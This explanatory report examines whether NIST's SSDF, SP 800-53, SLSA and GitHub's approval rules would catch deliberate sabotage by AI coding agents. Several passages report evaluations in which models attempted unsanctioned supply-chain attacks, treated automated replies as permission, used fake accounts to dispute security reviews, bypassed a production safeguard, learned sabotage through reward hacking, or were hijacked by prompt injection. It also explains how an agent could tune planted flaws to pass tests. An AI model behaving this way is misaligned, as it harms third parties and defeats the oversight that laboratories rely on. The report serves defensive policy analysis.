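# Secure development and change-management controls when AI writes security-critical code

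## How does a code change reach production, and what is different when an AI writes it?

Software organisations try to keep bad code out of the systems they run by checking every change before it takes effect. Somebody proposes the change, automated tests run on it, a second person reads it in a step called code review, and a deployment process puts it into service reversibly. Change management is the wider set of rules about who may propose, approve, deploy and reverse a change to a running system. Published standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Secure Software Development Framework, describe much of this practice. It was developed for human authors, who often make mistakes but rarely intend harm.

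An AI coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. Some AI companies now use these agents to write most of their own software, which can include the software that protects their models. So it matters whether existing checks would detect a subtle flaw that an agent added on purpose.

Anthropic and Google both report that AI writes most of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (made part of its shared code) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that reach production and that its records attribute to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai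 (2026), stated in April that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the 2024 share at 25%. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both sell AI coding tools. Their percentages are not comparable because Pichai did not define his measure.

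The volume of code may matter more for review than the share written by AI. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic fairly warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read them. The company says human review has become a bottleneck, and an AI reviewer now also reads each proposed change before it can merge.

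### One change, from request to running system

The following example is invented, but it follows the ordinary steps of a code change. A laboratory keeps the weights of its newest model in a protected store. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. For each request to the store, a small service checks whether the account may read the file. An engineer asks an AI coding agent to change the service so that an outside evaluation team can read one model's weights for two weeks.

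The agent starts on a separate copy of the code, and how much damage it can do depends on its permissions. If its account cannot reach the live service or the real weights, a bad edit affects only the copy. But if the engineer has lent the agent a personal login with full rights, it can skip every later step on the path to production.

When the edit is ready, the agent opens a pull request, which submits the proposed code changes for checks and approval before they join the shared code. The pull request shows line by line what would change and which account proposed it. If the system blocks every other way to change the shared code, this prevents unrecorded changes, but it does not filter changes by content.

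Automated tests run next. Each test gives the service a known case and compares the result with the expected one. For example, tests might check that an evaluator's account can get the file and a stranger's cannot. Many organisations also run scanners that search the code for known dangerous patterns, such as a password written into a file. Tests stop a change only if it breaks something their author thought to check, and the agent may well have written the new tests too. If nobody wrote a test for day fifteen, when the evaluators' access should be over, the tests pass whatever the service does that day.

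In this example, a person then reviews the change. This is the step where someone can compare the change with the original request and ask why a particular line is there. A reviewer can catch the problem on day fifteen even if no test covers it. Whether they do depends on how well they know the service and how much time they have.

Merging makes the proposed change part of the shared code. Rules can block the merge until tests pass and a named approver has signed off, and can void the approval if the author edits the change afterwards. However, a change can satisfy these rules even if the approver reviewed it carelessly.

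A build system then turns the merged source into the package that the servers run, usually pulling in outside libraries. This package could differ from what the reviewer read. Laboratories can guard against this with provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of software came from and who or what changed it. Good provenance ties the package to the reviewed source, but it doesn't catch flaws that were already in that source.

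Deployment puts the package on live servers, often just a few at first, while monitoring software tracks errors and unusual traffic. This lets engineers quickly stop a change that fails visibly, such as one that locks everyone out, but a change that wrongly lets in one account may not produce an error.

Finally, rollback restores the earlier version, which ends the damage from most faults. It helps much less with this service, because if someone copies the weights on day fifteen, restoring the old code on day sixteen does not retrieve the copy. The checks before deployment therefore matter more here than for a page that displays a usage chart.

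Besides access control, a laboratory's infrastructure includes training code, which determines the data and rewards that shape the next model, and monitoring code, which records what people and agents do on the laboratory's machines. It also includes the deployment pipeline, which carries out the steps above. A flaw in the pipeline can weaken the checks on every later change. An agent that edits the monitoring code or the pipeline is changing controls on its own work.

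Laboratories still have practical reasons to give agents access to their systems. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude isolated the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken two to three days without Claude.

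### Mistake, vulnerability, backdoor, sabotage

A mistake is an unintended error. The agent might set the end date a day too early and lock the evaluators out, which annoys them but does no lasting harm. If it instead writes code that never ends their access, the mistake has created a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could use to get past the system's protections. A weakness of this kind is called a vulnerability however it arose.

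A backdoor is a deliberately planted way to gain access or trigger behaviour that the system's owners did not authorise. Sabotage is broader and covers any deliberate change meant to cause harm or weaken a safeguard. It would include a backdoor that the agent planted to let someone steal the weights, and a change that stops the service from recording who read them.

Access that never expires can look the same in the code whether it was accidental or deliberate. A reviewer who spots it can block it without determining which. But intent still matters to anyone designing the checks, because it affects where flaws appear.

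### Three sources of harmful code

Honest error is the familiar source. The agent misreads the request or forgets a case, much as a tired programmer might.

An outsider can also manipulate an agent into doing harm, even if the agent has no harmful tendencies of its own. Agents read text that their operators did not write, such as bug reports, web pages and the documentation of outside libraries, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the attacker takes over what the agent does. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested this on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers combined a hijacking attack with two conventional software vulnerabilities, and according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025),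 the full attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have given an attacker remote control of the systems that the agent could reach in that session. The testers were specialists with early access, and ChatGPT Agent is not primarily a coding tool, so this rate does not estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed against a coding agent.

The remaining source is a tendency, left by training, for the model to pursue an aim of its own that nobody requested. The aim need not be grand or in any sense conscious. For example, a model might weaken a security check because the check keeps it from finishing a task.

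Controls built to catch honest mistakes can fail badly against deliberate sabotage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that tests catch 70% of the mistakes in a service and human review catches 60% of the rest. Then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%, of the mistakes reach production. This calculation assumes that flaws are not chosen to evade the checks, but a saboteur can choose ones that do. An AI agent that can run the tests before submitting can keep revising its code until they pass with the flaw still in place. The tests then catch nothing, and 40% of such flaws reach production even if reviewers do as well as before. If the agent also favours flaws that reviewers seldom notice, review catches less than 60%. A detection rate (the share of flawed changes that a control flags) measured on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well the control detects sabotage, and probably overstates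 it.

A second difference is that whoever plants a vulnerability knows where it is from the start, while an accidental one that gets missed can sit in a service for years without anyone finding it.

A laboratory can guard against manipulation by restricting what an agent reads and treating outside text as suspect, but this does not help if a harmful aim comes from the model's own training, because there is no hostile text to filter out. Employers also rely on background checks, dismissal and the threat of prosecution to keep human insiders honest, and it is hard to see how those would work on a model.

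### Evidence on deliberate harm

People in the field treat this worry as practical rather than theoretical mainly because of two results about how models behave.

One is a November 2025 study by Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that, in one experiment, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The study found that learning to cheat could also lead to deception and sabotage, and the model tried to sabotage research code. Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment is evidence that ordinary-looking training can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the models that companies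 deploy behave this way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced the other result in September 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Nobody had asked the model for a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target depends on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Souly and colleagues count an attack as completed if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source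 project, even if the project's maintainer blocked it.

Other AI models simulated every response, so the agent touched no real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that should block this kind of activity, were off because the institute wanted to measure what the model attempts with no interventions. The researchers also generated the 100 scenarios with guidance on what was likely to draw out the behaviour, so the 29% figure does not estimate how often it occurs in everyday coding. Souly and colleagues regard the main limitation as the possibility that the model acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Some runs also used up their budget before the attack could go further, so the results may understate how far the model would go.

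Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, the model requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. An approval step therefore offers little protection if an automated message can satisfy it. In some runs, the model also used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

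Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulation. In July 2026 AISI recorded 19 actions by models under test to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate cases. The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched the classifiers off. He has a point, because an agent told to break into something is very different from one adjusting an access list. But the agent approached people who were not its assigned targets, which should concern a laboratory that relies on its agents to stay within an assignment.

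A different simulation, of 54,218 tasks, is closer to the model-weights example. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security vendor's post, reports 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra, about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the model modified a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. A flag does not establish intent. The rate is low, but at a few thousand agent tasks a day it would still mean a serious flag of some kind daily.

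None of these results is a confirmed case of an agent hiding a backdoor in its own developer's systems. The incidents that Help Net Security lists for 2026 are break-ins to other organisations' systems: the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, three organisations that Claude models reached during Anthropic's evaluations, and Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The list is short and could not include an undiscovered backdoor, so it cannot establish that no such case exists.

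## What does NIST's Secure Software Development Framework require, and does it cover an untrustworthy AI author?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) as SP 800-218. Private companies use it voluntarily, so it does not by itself require anything of an AI laboratory. It still matters commercially because NIST intends it as a common language for software buyers and suppliers, and a buyer can write its practices into a contract.

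The framework refers to deliberate harm in several places, but an organisation can follow every task in it without any person reading the code an AI agent wrote.

### Practices, tasks and optional examples

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) sorts its advice into four groups, with 21 practices divided into 49 tasks. Prepare the Organization (PO) covers people, policies and tools. Protect the Software (PS) deals with tampering and unauthorised access. Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) covers design, coding, review and testing. Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) deals with flaws that remain after release.

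A practice is a goal with a short explanation of why it helps. A task is an action that an organisation may need to take to reach the goal, and most tasks come with examples of how to carry them out. For instance, practice PS.1 is to protect code from unauthorised access and tampering. Its only task, PS.1.1, is to store code so that only authorised people, tools and services can access it. One example under that task is to have the code's owner approve other people's changes.

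An organisation can ignore all of the examples if it performs the task some other way. The tasks are flexible too, since organisations are supposed to weigh risk, cost and feasibility when deciding which practices to use and how much effort to spend on each. NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, describes the framework as a basis for planning rather than a checklist.

The framework is this loose for good reasons. The same document has to suit a small software firm and a manufacturer of industrial control systems, and detailed instructions would soon go out of date. In the draft, Booth and colleagues also maintain that the practices are clear enough not to leave too much open to interpretation, but that is hard to accept on the question of who has to read a code change.

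### Which version applies?

NIST published the original framework in April 2020 and version 1.1 in February 2022, when AI systems wrote very little production code. In July 2024 it added SP 800-218A, a supplement for organisations that develop AI models. A presidential order in June 2025 told NIST to update its guidance on developing and delivering software securely and reliably. NIST responded with Booth and colleagues' draft of version 1.2, which was published on 17 December 2025 and open for public comment until 30 January 2026.

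NIST planned to release the final text of version 1.2 by 31 March 2026. When NIST updated the project page on 13 April, the page still listed version 1.1 as final, and the draft was the newest entry in NIST's *News and Updates* that spring. NIST may have finished version 1.2 since then, and the final wording could differ from the draft.

The differences between version 1.1 and the draft matter little for sabotage. The draft adds two practices, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on reliable updates, which includes staged release and rollback. It also adds examples elsewhere and rewords two tasks about finding vulnerabilities after release. Its change log lists no new wording for the tasks on protecting or reviewing code, so a laboratory that follows version 1.1 today is working from the same text for those tasks, apart from small edits.

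The draft does not mention AI, either as an author of code or as a reviewer. NIST asked the public whether the draft needed more examples or other changes, but did not ask specifically about AI. The most relevant part is a new task, PO.6.1, under which organisations should improve their development environments in response to new threats and as they adopt new tools. An AI coding agent is a new tool and could be a new threat. The examples under PO.6.1 mostly concern scanning what suppliers deliver and tightening network access, but one, keeping logs detailed enough for a security team to reconstruct quickly what happened, would help with agents.

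### Five places where the framework bears on sabotage

Suppose the agent in the model-weights example deliberately leaves the outside evaluators' access open after day fourteen, and the automated tests pass. The table shows how the most relevant parts of the draft apply to this flaw.

| Task | Assumption about the author | Could it catch the planted flaw? | Can an organisation comply with no person reading the change? |
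|---|---|---|---|
| PO.5.1 and PO.5.2: separate and protect development environments and developers' machines | Threats may be internal, but the examples mainly address misused or excessive access | No, though it limits what the agent can reach, and monitoring may show odd behaviour | Yes. Neither task involves reading code |
| PS.1.1: give only authorised people, tools and services access to code | An authorised author is acceptable, and the danger is an unauthorised change | Only if the organisation adopts owner approval and the owner notices the flaw | Yes. Owner approval is an optional example |
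| PW.5.1: follow secure coding practices | The author wants to write secure code but may slip | Unlikely, unless the organisation proves mathematically that access ends | Yes. Tools can do the independent checking |
| PW.7.1: choose code review by a person, code analysis by tools, or both | None stated | No. The task is only to choose a method | Yes. An organisation may choose tools alone |
| PW.7.2: carry out the chosen review or analysis and record the issues | Mostly honest, but one example concerns backdoors | Possibly, if an expert compares the change with the original request | Yes, if the organisation chose tools alone under PW.7.1 |

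Practice PO.5 calls for strong protection of development environments against "internal and external threats". An ordinary reading of "internal threats" includes an AI agent with a harmful aim. The practice's examples include separating development systems from live ones, limiting internet connections to what is necessary, and monitoring every use of privileged access, all of which would restrict such an agent. Limiting connections should prevent lapses like the one in AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra, where internet access appeared to be on by accident.

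These measures control where the agent can act but don't examine the code it submits through the normal route, and some of them work less well for an agent than for a person. The draft suggests multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. An agent running inside an engineer's session can use the login the engineer has already completed. The draft also advises organisations to minimise direct human access to build services and similar systems, which is sensible when people are the main risk. A laboratory could follow that advice by giving the work to an AI agent, which would give control of its pipeline to the author it understands least.

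PS.1 aims to prevent unauthorised changes, "both inadvertent and intentional", so NIST did have deliberate tampering in mind. But it is hard to call the change in the example unauthorised, because an engineer requested it, the agent used a permitted account, and it passed the laboratory's approval rules. Nobody authorised permanent access for the evaluators, but access restrictions and digital signatures cannot catch this because they establish who made a change, not whether it does what the engineer asked for.

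PS.1.1 also has an example about tracking all changes to an individual account. This would not catch the flaw before release, but it could help a great deal afterwards, because if the agent has its own account, the laboratory can find one planted flaw and then pull up everything else the agent changed. Task RV.3.3 in the draft supports such a search, as it calls for looking for similar vulnerabilities rather than waiting for outside reports. If the agent used the engineer's account, the record mixes its work with hers.

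A shared account also weakens owner approval. The draft suggests naming a group or team as the owner of each project's code, and having the owner approve changes made "by others". Suppose the engineer belongs to the team that owns the access service, and the agent submits its work under her name. The change then looks like the owner's own, and the example doesn't call for anyone to approve it. (NIST's separate catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and the supply-chain standard SLSA deal with approval more directly.)

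PW.5.1 includes the good principle that developers should review their own code as a complement to review by others, not a replacement for it. When an AI agent writes the code, it is unclear who counts as the developer. If it is the engineer, self-review means that a person reads the code before submitting it, which is useful. If it is the agent, self-review does not protect against sabotage, because the agent already knows about any flaw it planted. The independent check can come from "other people or tools", so a second AI system would satisfy the example, and the draft does not prohibit using another copy of the same model.

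A new example under PW.5.1 is more promising. It recommends formal methods where appropriate, especially for high-risk code. These methods prove mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. For the access service, the requirement might be that no evaluator's account can read the weights after the end date. A sound proof attempt would fail on the planted flaw whether or not the author was honest. But someone has to write the requirement correctly and keep the agent from altering it. The proof also covers only that requirement, so a different flaw in the same service could go undetected.

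### Review by a person, or analysis by a tool

Under task PW.7.1, organisations decide whether to use code review "and/or" code analysis, and that choice determines whether a person reads the code at all. The draft defines code review as a person looking directly at the code to find issues. Code analysis means using tools to find issues, either fully automatically or together with a person.

An AI system that reads a pull request performs code analysis under these definitions, even if its comments read like a human reviewer's. A laboratory can therefore satisfy PW.7.1 by having one AI system write a change and another check it. NIST probably did not intend this, since the same definitions appeared in version 1.1, when an automated tool usually meant a pattern scanner and few people would have thought one could replace a human reviewer.

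PW.7.2 then calls for the organisation to carry out whatever it chose and record the issues it finds. In one example, a person reviews a scanning tool's reports, but sees only what the tool flagged. If the tool finds nothing wrong with the evaluators' access, nobody looks at it.

The most relevant sentence in the draft is another example under PW.7.2: "Use expert reviewers to check code for backdoors and other malicious content." This describes the right task, and an expert who knows the access service might well ask what happens on day fifteen. But the draft does not specify which changes need such a reviewer or what makes someone an expert. No laboratory merging code at the rate Anthropic's engineers now do could send every change to a specialist, so it would have to choose. The draft offers little help with that choice because it does not rank its examples by importance, and gives expert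 review for backdoors the same standing as keeping lessons learned in a wiki.

Design review, under PW.2.1, has a similar gap. An organisation should have each design reviewed by a "qualified person" who had no part in it, by automated processes, or by both. In the draft, Booth and colleagues deliberately leave "qualified person" undefined and ask each organisation to define it. One laboratory might require years of experience with access control, while another might accept anyone who has finished a training course. In the example, a careful reviewer might ask for a separate system, which the agent cannot edit, to end the evaluators' access, so that the agent's flaw would do no harm.

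### What the AI supplement adds

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts version 1.1 of NIST's framework for developers of AI models. NIST calls it a community profile, meaning a version of the framework for a particular use. It gives each task a suggested priority and adds recommendations (things an organisation should do) and considerations (things it should consider doing).

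Most of the additions are about securing an AI model against other people. Laboratories should keep model weights in protected storage, check training data for tampering, and scan models for malware and backdoors. Securing a model is a different problem from distrusting the code it writes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has put into the model, perhaps by corrupting its training data. The access flaw is in ordinary software that the model wrote, so scanning the model would not find it.

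Scanning the agent before it starts work is still worthwhile, since an outsider may have tampered with it. But Booth and colleagues warn in the profile that some models are so complex that they are hard to inspect thoroughly. A harmful tendency that came from normal training would be even harder to find, because there is no inserted malware to look for.

Some of the profile's protections for weights would still help in the example. The profile recommends additional safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as encryption and multi-party authorisation, which requires more than one party to agree to an action. If a second party had to approve each reading of the weights, the evaluators could not copy them on day fifteen using only their leftover access. The profile also suggests that organisations consider preventing all human access to weights. That would reduce theft by employees but would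 not restrict an AI agent, although the profile separately recommends giving every account the least access it needs.

The profile's one direct statement on AI-written code, in its section on scope, is that its practices do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code. This rests on the assumption that organisations should evaluate all code for vulnerabilities and other issues before use. Two years later, CIS and SAFECode (2026), two organisations that publish software security guidance, similarly wrote in an assessment guide based on the SSDF that AI-generated code should go through the same testing, review and validation as human-written code.

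Equal treatment makes sense because a flaw is just as dangerous whoever wrote it, and authorship is often mixed, for example when a person edits an agent's draft. If a laboratory relaxed its checks for human authors, an agent would also have a reason to pass its work off as a person's. But the value of equal treatment depends on the checks, and applying checks built for honest mistakes to every author does not make them suitable for catching sabotage. The profile also keeps the "and/or" of PW.7.1, so "evaluate" need not mean that a person reads the code.

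The profile also has a gap in scope, because it covers the development of AI models and their integration into other software but excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. On a plain reading, a coding agent working inside a laboratory is an AI system in operation. The profile therefore appears not to cover how the laboratory runs and supervises the agent, even though it covers the training code that the agent edits.

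A few additions nonetheless come close to distrusting an AI author:

- Under PO.4.1, organisations should consider requiring a person's review and approval for security checks beyond certain risk thresholds.
- Under PW.1.1, they should consider checking that an AI model is not in a position to make significant security decisions without a person involved.
- A new high-priority task, PO.5.3, is to monitor the behaviour of software in development environments continuously. Its recommendations include alerts when activity involving an AI model passes a risk threshold.
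- Under RV.2.2, organisations should consider being ready to stop using an AI model at any time.

A laboratory that applied all of these to its own coding agents would be much better placed. For example, an agent that could both edit the access service and approve the edit would make a significant security decision alone, which the check under PW.1.1 should reveal. Yet three of the four are only considerations, and the laboratory sets the thresholds. PO.5.3 is the firmest of the four, but NIST did not carry it over as a task in the version 1.2 draft, where continuous monitoring appears only among the examples. Elsewhere the profile favours automation, with a note that automated tools would ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing AI model development.

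The profile's edit to PW.2.1, the design review task, shows how NIST could go further. The general framework accepts a qualified person "and/or" automated processes. The profile changes this to "and", so AI developers who follow the task need both. NIST made no such change to PW.7.1, so under its AI guidance an independent person should review the design of the access service, but nobody has to read the code that implements it.

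### Compliance and detection

An organisation complies with the SSDF when it carries out the practices it has selected and can show that it did. It can therefore comply fully even if its checks flag none of the flawed changes.

In an invented example, two laboratories each make 10,000 code changes, 20 of which contain planted flaws. The first relies on automated tools, which flag one of the 20 flaws and 500 harmless changes, so they flag flawed and harmless changes at about the same rate, 5%. The second sends its most sensitive changes to expert reviewers, who flag 10 of the planted flaws (50%) and 50 harmless changes. Both laboratories can truthfully report that they perform PW.7.1 and PW.7.2. The first can show an assessor 501 recorded issues and the second only 60, even though the first let 19 planted flaws into production and the second let in 10.

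A defender of the framework could fairly object that this treats it as a checklist, which NIST advises against. The PW group's stated aim is software with minimal security vulnerabilities, and a laboratory that releases 19 backdoors has not achieved that, whatever its records show. Under the framework, organisations should also identify their own threats (PW.1.1) and assess high-risk areas, such as access control, more rigorously. A laboratory that lists sabotage by its own coding agent as a threat would therefore have good reason to adopt expert review for backdoors, owner approval and formal proof. The framework allows all of these measures and already contains much of the vocabulary needed to describe them.

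This is right about what a conscientious laboratory can do with the SSDF, but it is less convincing as a reason for outsiders to rely on a claim of compliance. "Minimal" has no numerical threshold, and nobody can observe whether the outcome was achieved while a planted flaw remains undiscovered. An assessor can examine the record of checks performed and issues found, but a missed flaw won't appear in it. Later failures and outside reports of ordinary bugs gradually show how good the checks were, but a saboteur has every reason to avoid flaws that would be exposed this way.

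A detection standard would fit naturally under the framework's PO.4.1, which asks organisations to define criteria for their security checks. The examples include performance indicators that show how effectively they are managing risk, and a laboratory could use its detection rate for planted flaws as one of its criteria. NIST leaves that decision to the laboratory, and would find it difficult to set one figure for everybody because the rate depends heavily on which flaws a test includes. For now, a customer who hears that a laboratory follows the SSDF should ask which of the optional examples it has adopted, for which code, and whether a person reads the changes that agents make to access controls.

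NIST could settle that last question with a change to PW.7.1 like the one it made to PW.2.1. For code that guards model weights or similar assets, the task could call for analysis by tools and review by a qualified person who neither wrote nor requested the change. Adding another example would achieve much less, since organisations can ignore examples. Even the stronger wording would only guarantee that someone reads the change, and that person could overlook access that never expires.

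## Who can approve a change that an AI agent wrote?

The SSDF mentions approval by a code's owner only as an optional example. NIST's larger catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, covers approval directly. It lists security controls for US federal agencies, and private organisations can adopt them too. Its wording predates AI coding agents, and a minor release in August 2025 did not change the five controls discussed here.

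### What SP 800-53 requires

Under CM-3, configuration change control, an organisation decides which types of change it will control. It then reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it with security in mind, and keeps a record. One example NIST gives is a change advisory board, a committee that approves proposed changes. The basic control does not set a number of approvers or require an approver to be a person.

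CM-4, impact analysis, calls for working out how a change could affect security before it takes effect. In its explanatory text, NIST expects people with security duties and suitable skills to do this. One optional enhancement is to try the change in a separate test environment and look for harm from several causes, including "intentional malice". Another is to verify after the change that the affected controls still work. This check would expose the agent's flaw in the model-weights example if somebody tried an evaluator's account after the two weeks ended.

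CM-5 restricts who can make changes. Its strictest relevant enhancement, CM-5(4) (dual authorisation), requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to the components the organisation selects. Both are accountable and need the expertise to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved. For the weights service, they would check whether access ends after day fourteen. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder.

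NIST's AC-5 control covers separation of duties, the principle that no single party should both make and approve a sensitive change. The organisation lists the duties that should be split between different people and sets permissions to match. In NIST's example, security staff who administer access controls do not also administer audits. By the same logic, an agent that edits the weights service should not be able to edit the code that records who read the weights.

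An AI agent is not an individual in the ordinary sense, and it cannot be held accountable the way an employee can. The explanatory text for AC-5 is looser. It divides duties among "different individuals or roles", so someone could argue that two agents with different roles satisfy it. AC-6, on least privilege, is a better guide. It applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf. An agent carrying out an engineer's instructions looks like such a process, so the engineer and her agent should count as one party.

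That is an interpretation, and NIST may eventually settle the question. It plans versions of the catalogue for single AI agents and for groups of agents, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no draft of either on 20 October 2026.

### People and robots in SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security standard for the path from source code to finished software. Its source track has four levels, from Level 1, which requires little more than version control, to Level 4, which requires two-party review. SLSA (2025) proposed Level 4 in April 2025.

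SLSA's *Source* distinguishes people from machines more clearly than SP 800-53 does. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A trusted robot is automation the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and no one acting alone may be able to influence its identity or codebase. At Level 4, at least two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch, which is a version of the code that the organisation has placed under enforced rules. Trusted robots don't count towards the two. Either one trusted person uploads the change and another reviews it, or two trusted persons review it. Any edits made during review must be reviewed too.

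However, an organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from a policy such as this one. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories (stores of code and its history) and Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside libraries. An AI coding agent fits this exemption poorly. A laboratory can stop any one engineer from altering the agent's program, but the agent's output also depends on its instructions, which one engineer may write. The agent could therefore technically meet the definition of a trusted robot while one person steers what it produces.

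### Four ways to approve the weights change

In the running example, an engineer asks an agent to give outside evaluators two weeks of access to a model's weights. The agent could cause harm by leaving the access open after the two weeks, and the engineer could cause harm by requesting access that nobody should have. The table therefore shows how many people judge the agent's code and how many of them had no part in the request.

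| Who approves | People who judge the code | Of these, people who did not request it | Dual authorisation, CM-5(4) | Two-party review, Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer who instructed the agent | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| A second engineer | 1, or 2 if the first engineer also reads it | 1 | Only if both engineers approve | Yes if the first engineer uploaded the change, otherwise only if both approve |
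| A second AI agent | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| An automatic rule | 0 | 0 | No | Only if the agent has a trusted robot's exemption |

The engineer who instructed the agent knows that the request said two weeks, so she may be the most likely to notice a missing end date. Her approval is therefore a check on the agent. But she also wants the task finished, and if she is misusing the agent, nobody else can stop her. Her approval can satisfy CM-3, which does not bar the requester from approving, but it breaches AC-5 if the laboratory has listed proposing and approving as duties to separate.

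A second engineer's approval is a check on both the agent and the first engineer. It can satisfy CM-3 and AC-5, but whether it satisfies SLSA's Level 4 depends on which account the agent used. One more reviewer is enough if the agent submitted its work under the first engineer's name, because she counts as the uploader. If the agent used its own account, no trusted person uploaded the change, so two people must review it. Laboratories should accept this extra review rather than return to shared logins, because separate accounts make agents' work much easier to trace.

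When a second AI agent approves a change, no human has judged it, however many flaws the agent finds. This arrangement meets the SSDF's task on code review and analysis. It might also meet the wording of CM-3 if the laboratory names the agent as an approver, but under CM-4, skilled people should still analyse the security impact.

An automatic rule might merge any change that passes all tests and touches fewer than 20 lines. A person judged that class of changes as a whole when writing the rule, and nobody reviews each change individually. CM-3 can allow this because the laboratory chooses which types of change to control, but it would be hard to justify excluding changes to a service that guards model weights.

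### How GitHub treats the person who gave the instruction

GitHub, a platform where organisations store code and review pull requests, offers a coding agent called Copilot. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if an organisation requires approvals, approval by the person who asked Copilot for the pull request does not count towards the required number. The rule in effect treats that person and the agent as one party, so another reviewer has to approve. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this keeps the review independent.

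This works only if the platform records who instructed the agent. If another company's agent submits its work through an ordinary automated account, GitHub may have no record of which engineer instructed it, and her approval might then count as independent.

GitHub also treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. By default, automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, do not run on the agent's changes until a person allows it. Because waiting for approval slows the work down, GitHub has let administrators turn this step off since March 2026 (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

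In September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that approvals from Copilot's AI reviewer can count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and any new edit cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended AI review to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent.

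Together, the two features might let Copilot approve code that Copilot wrote. The September announcement does not exclude that case, but Microsoft's guide says Copilot's pull requests need human approval before merging. An organisation that relies on human approval should test what its settings allow.

### Amazon and senior approval

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, treated AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers in two incidents did not need the usual approval from a second person. One was an outage in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes.

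Amazon replied that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It denied that a second event had affected AWS. The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. If an engineer has excessive permissions, a tool inherits them and nobody else has to approve the change, then change control has failed, whether the engineer or the tool took the final step. AWS has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access, but The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

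A separate dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting to discuss them. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted changes.

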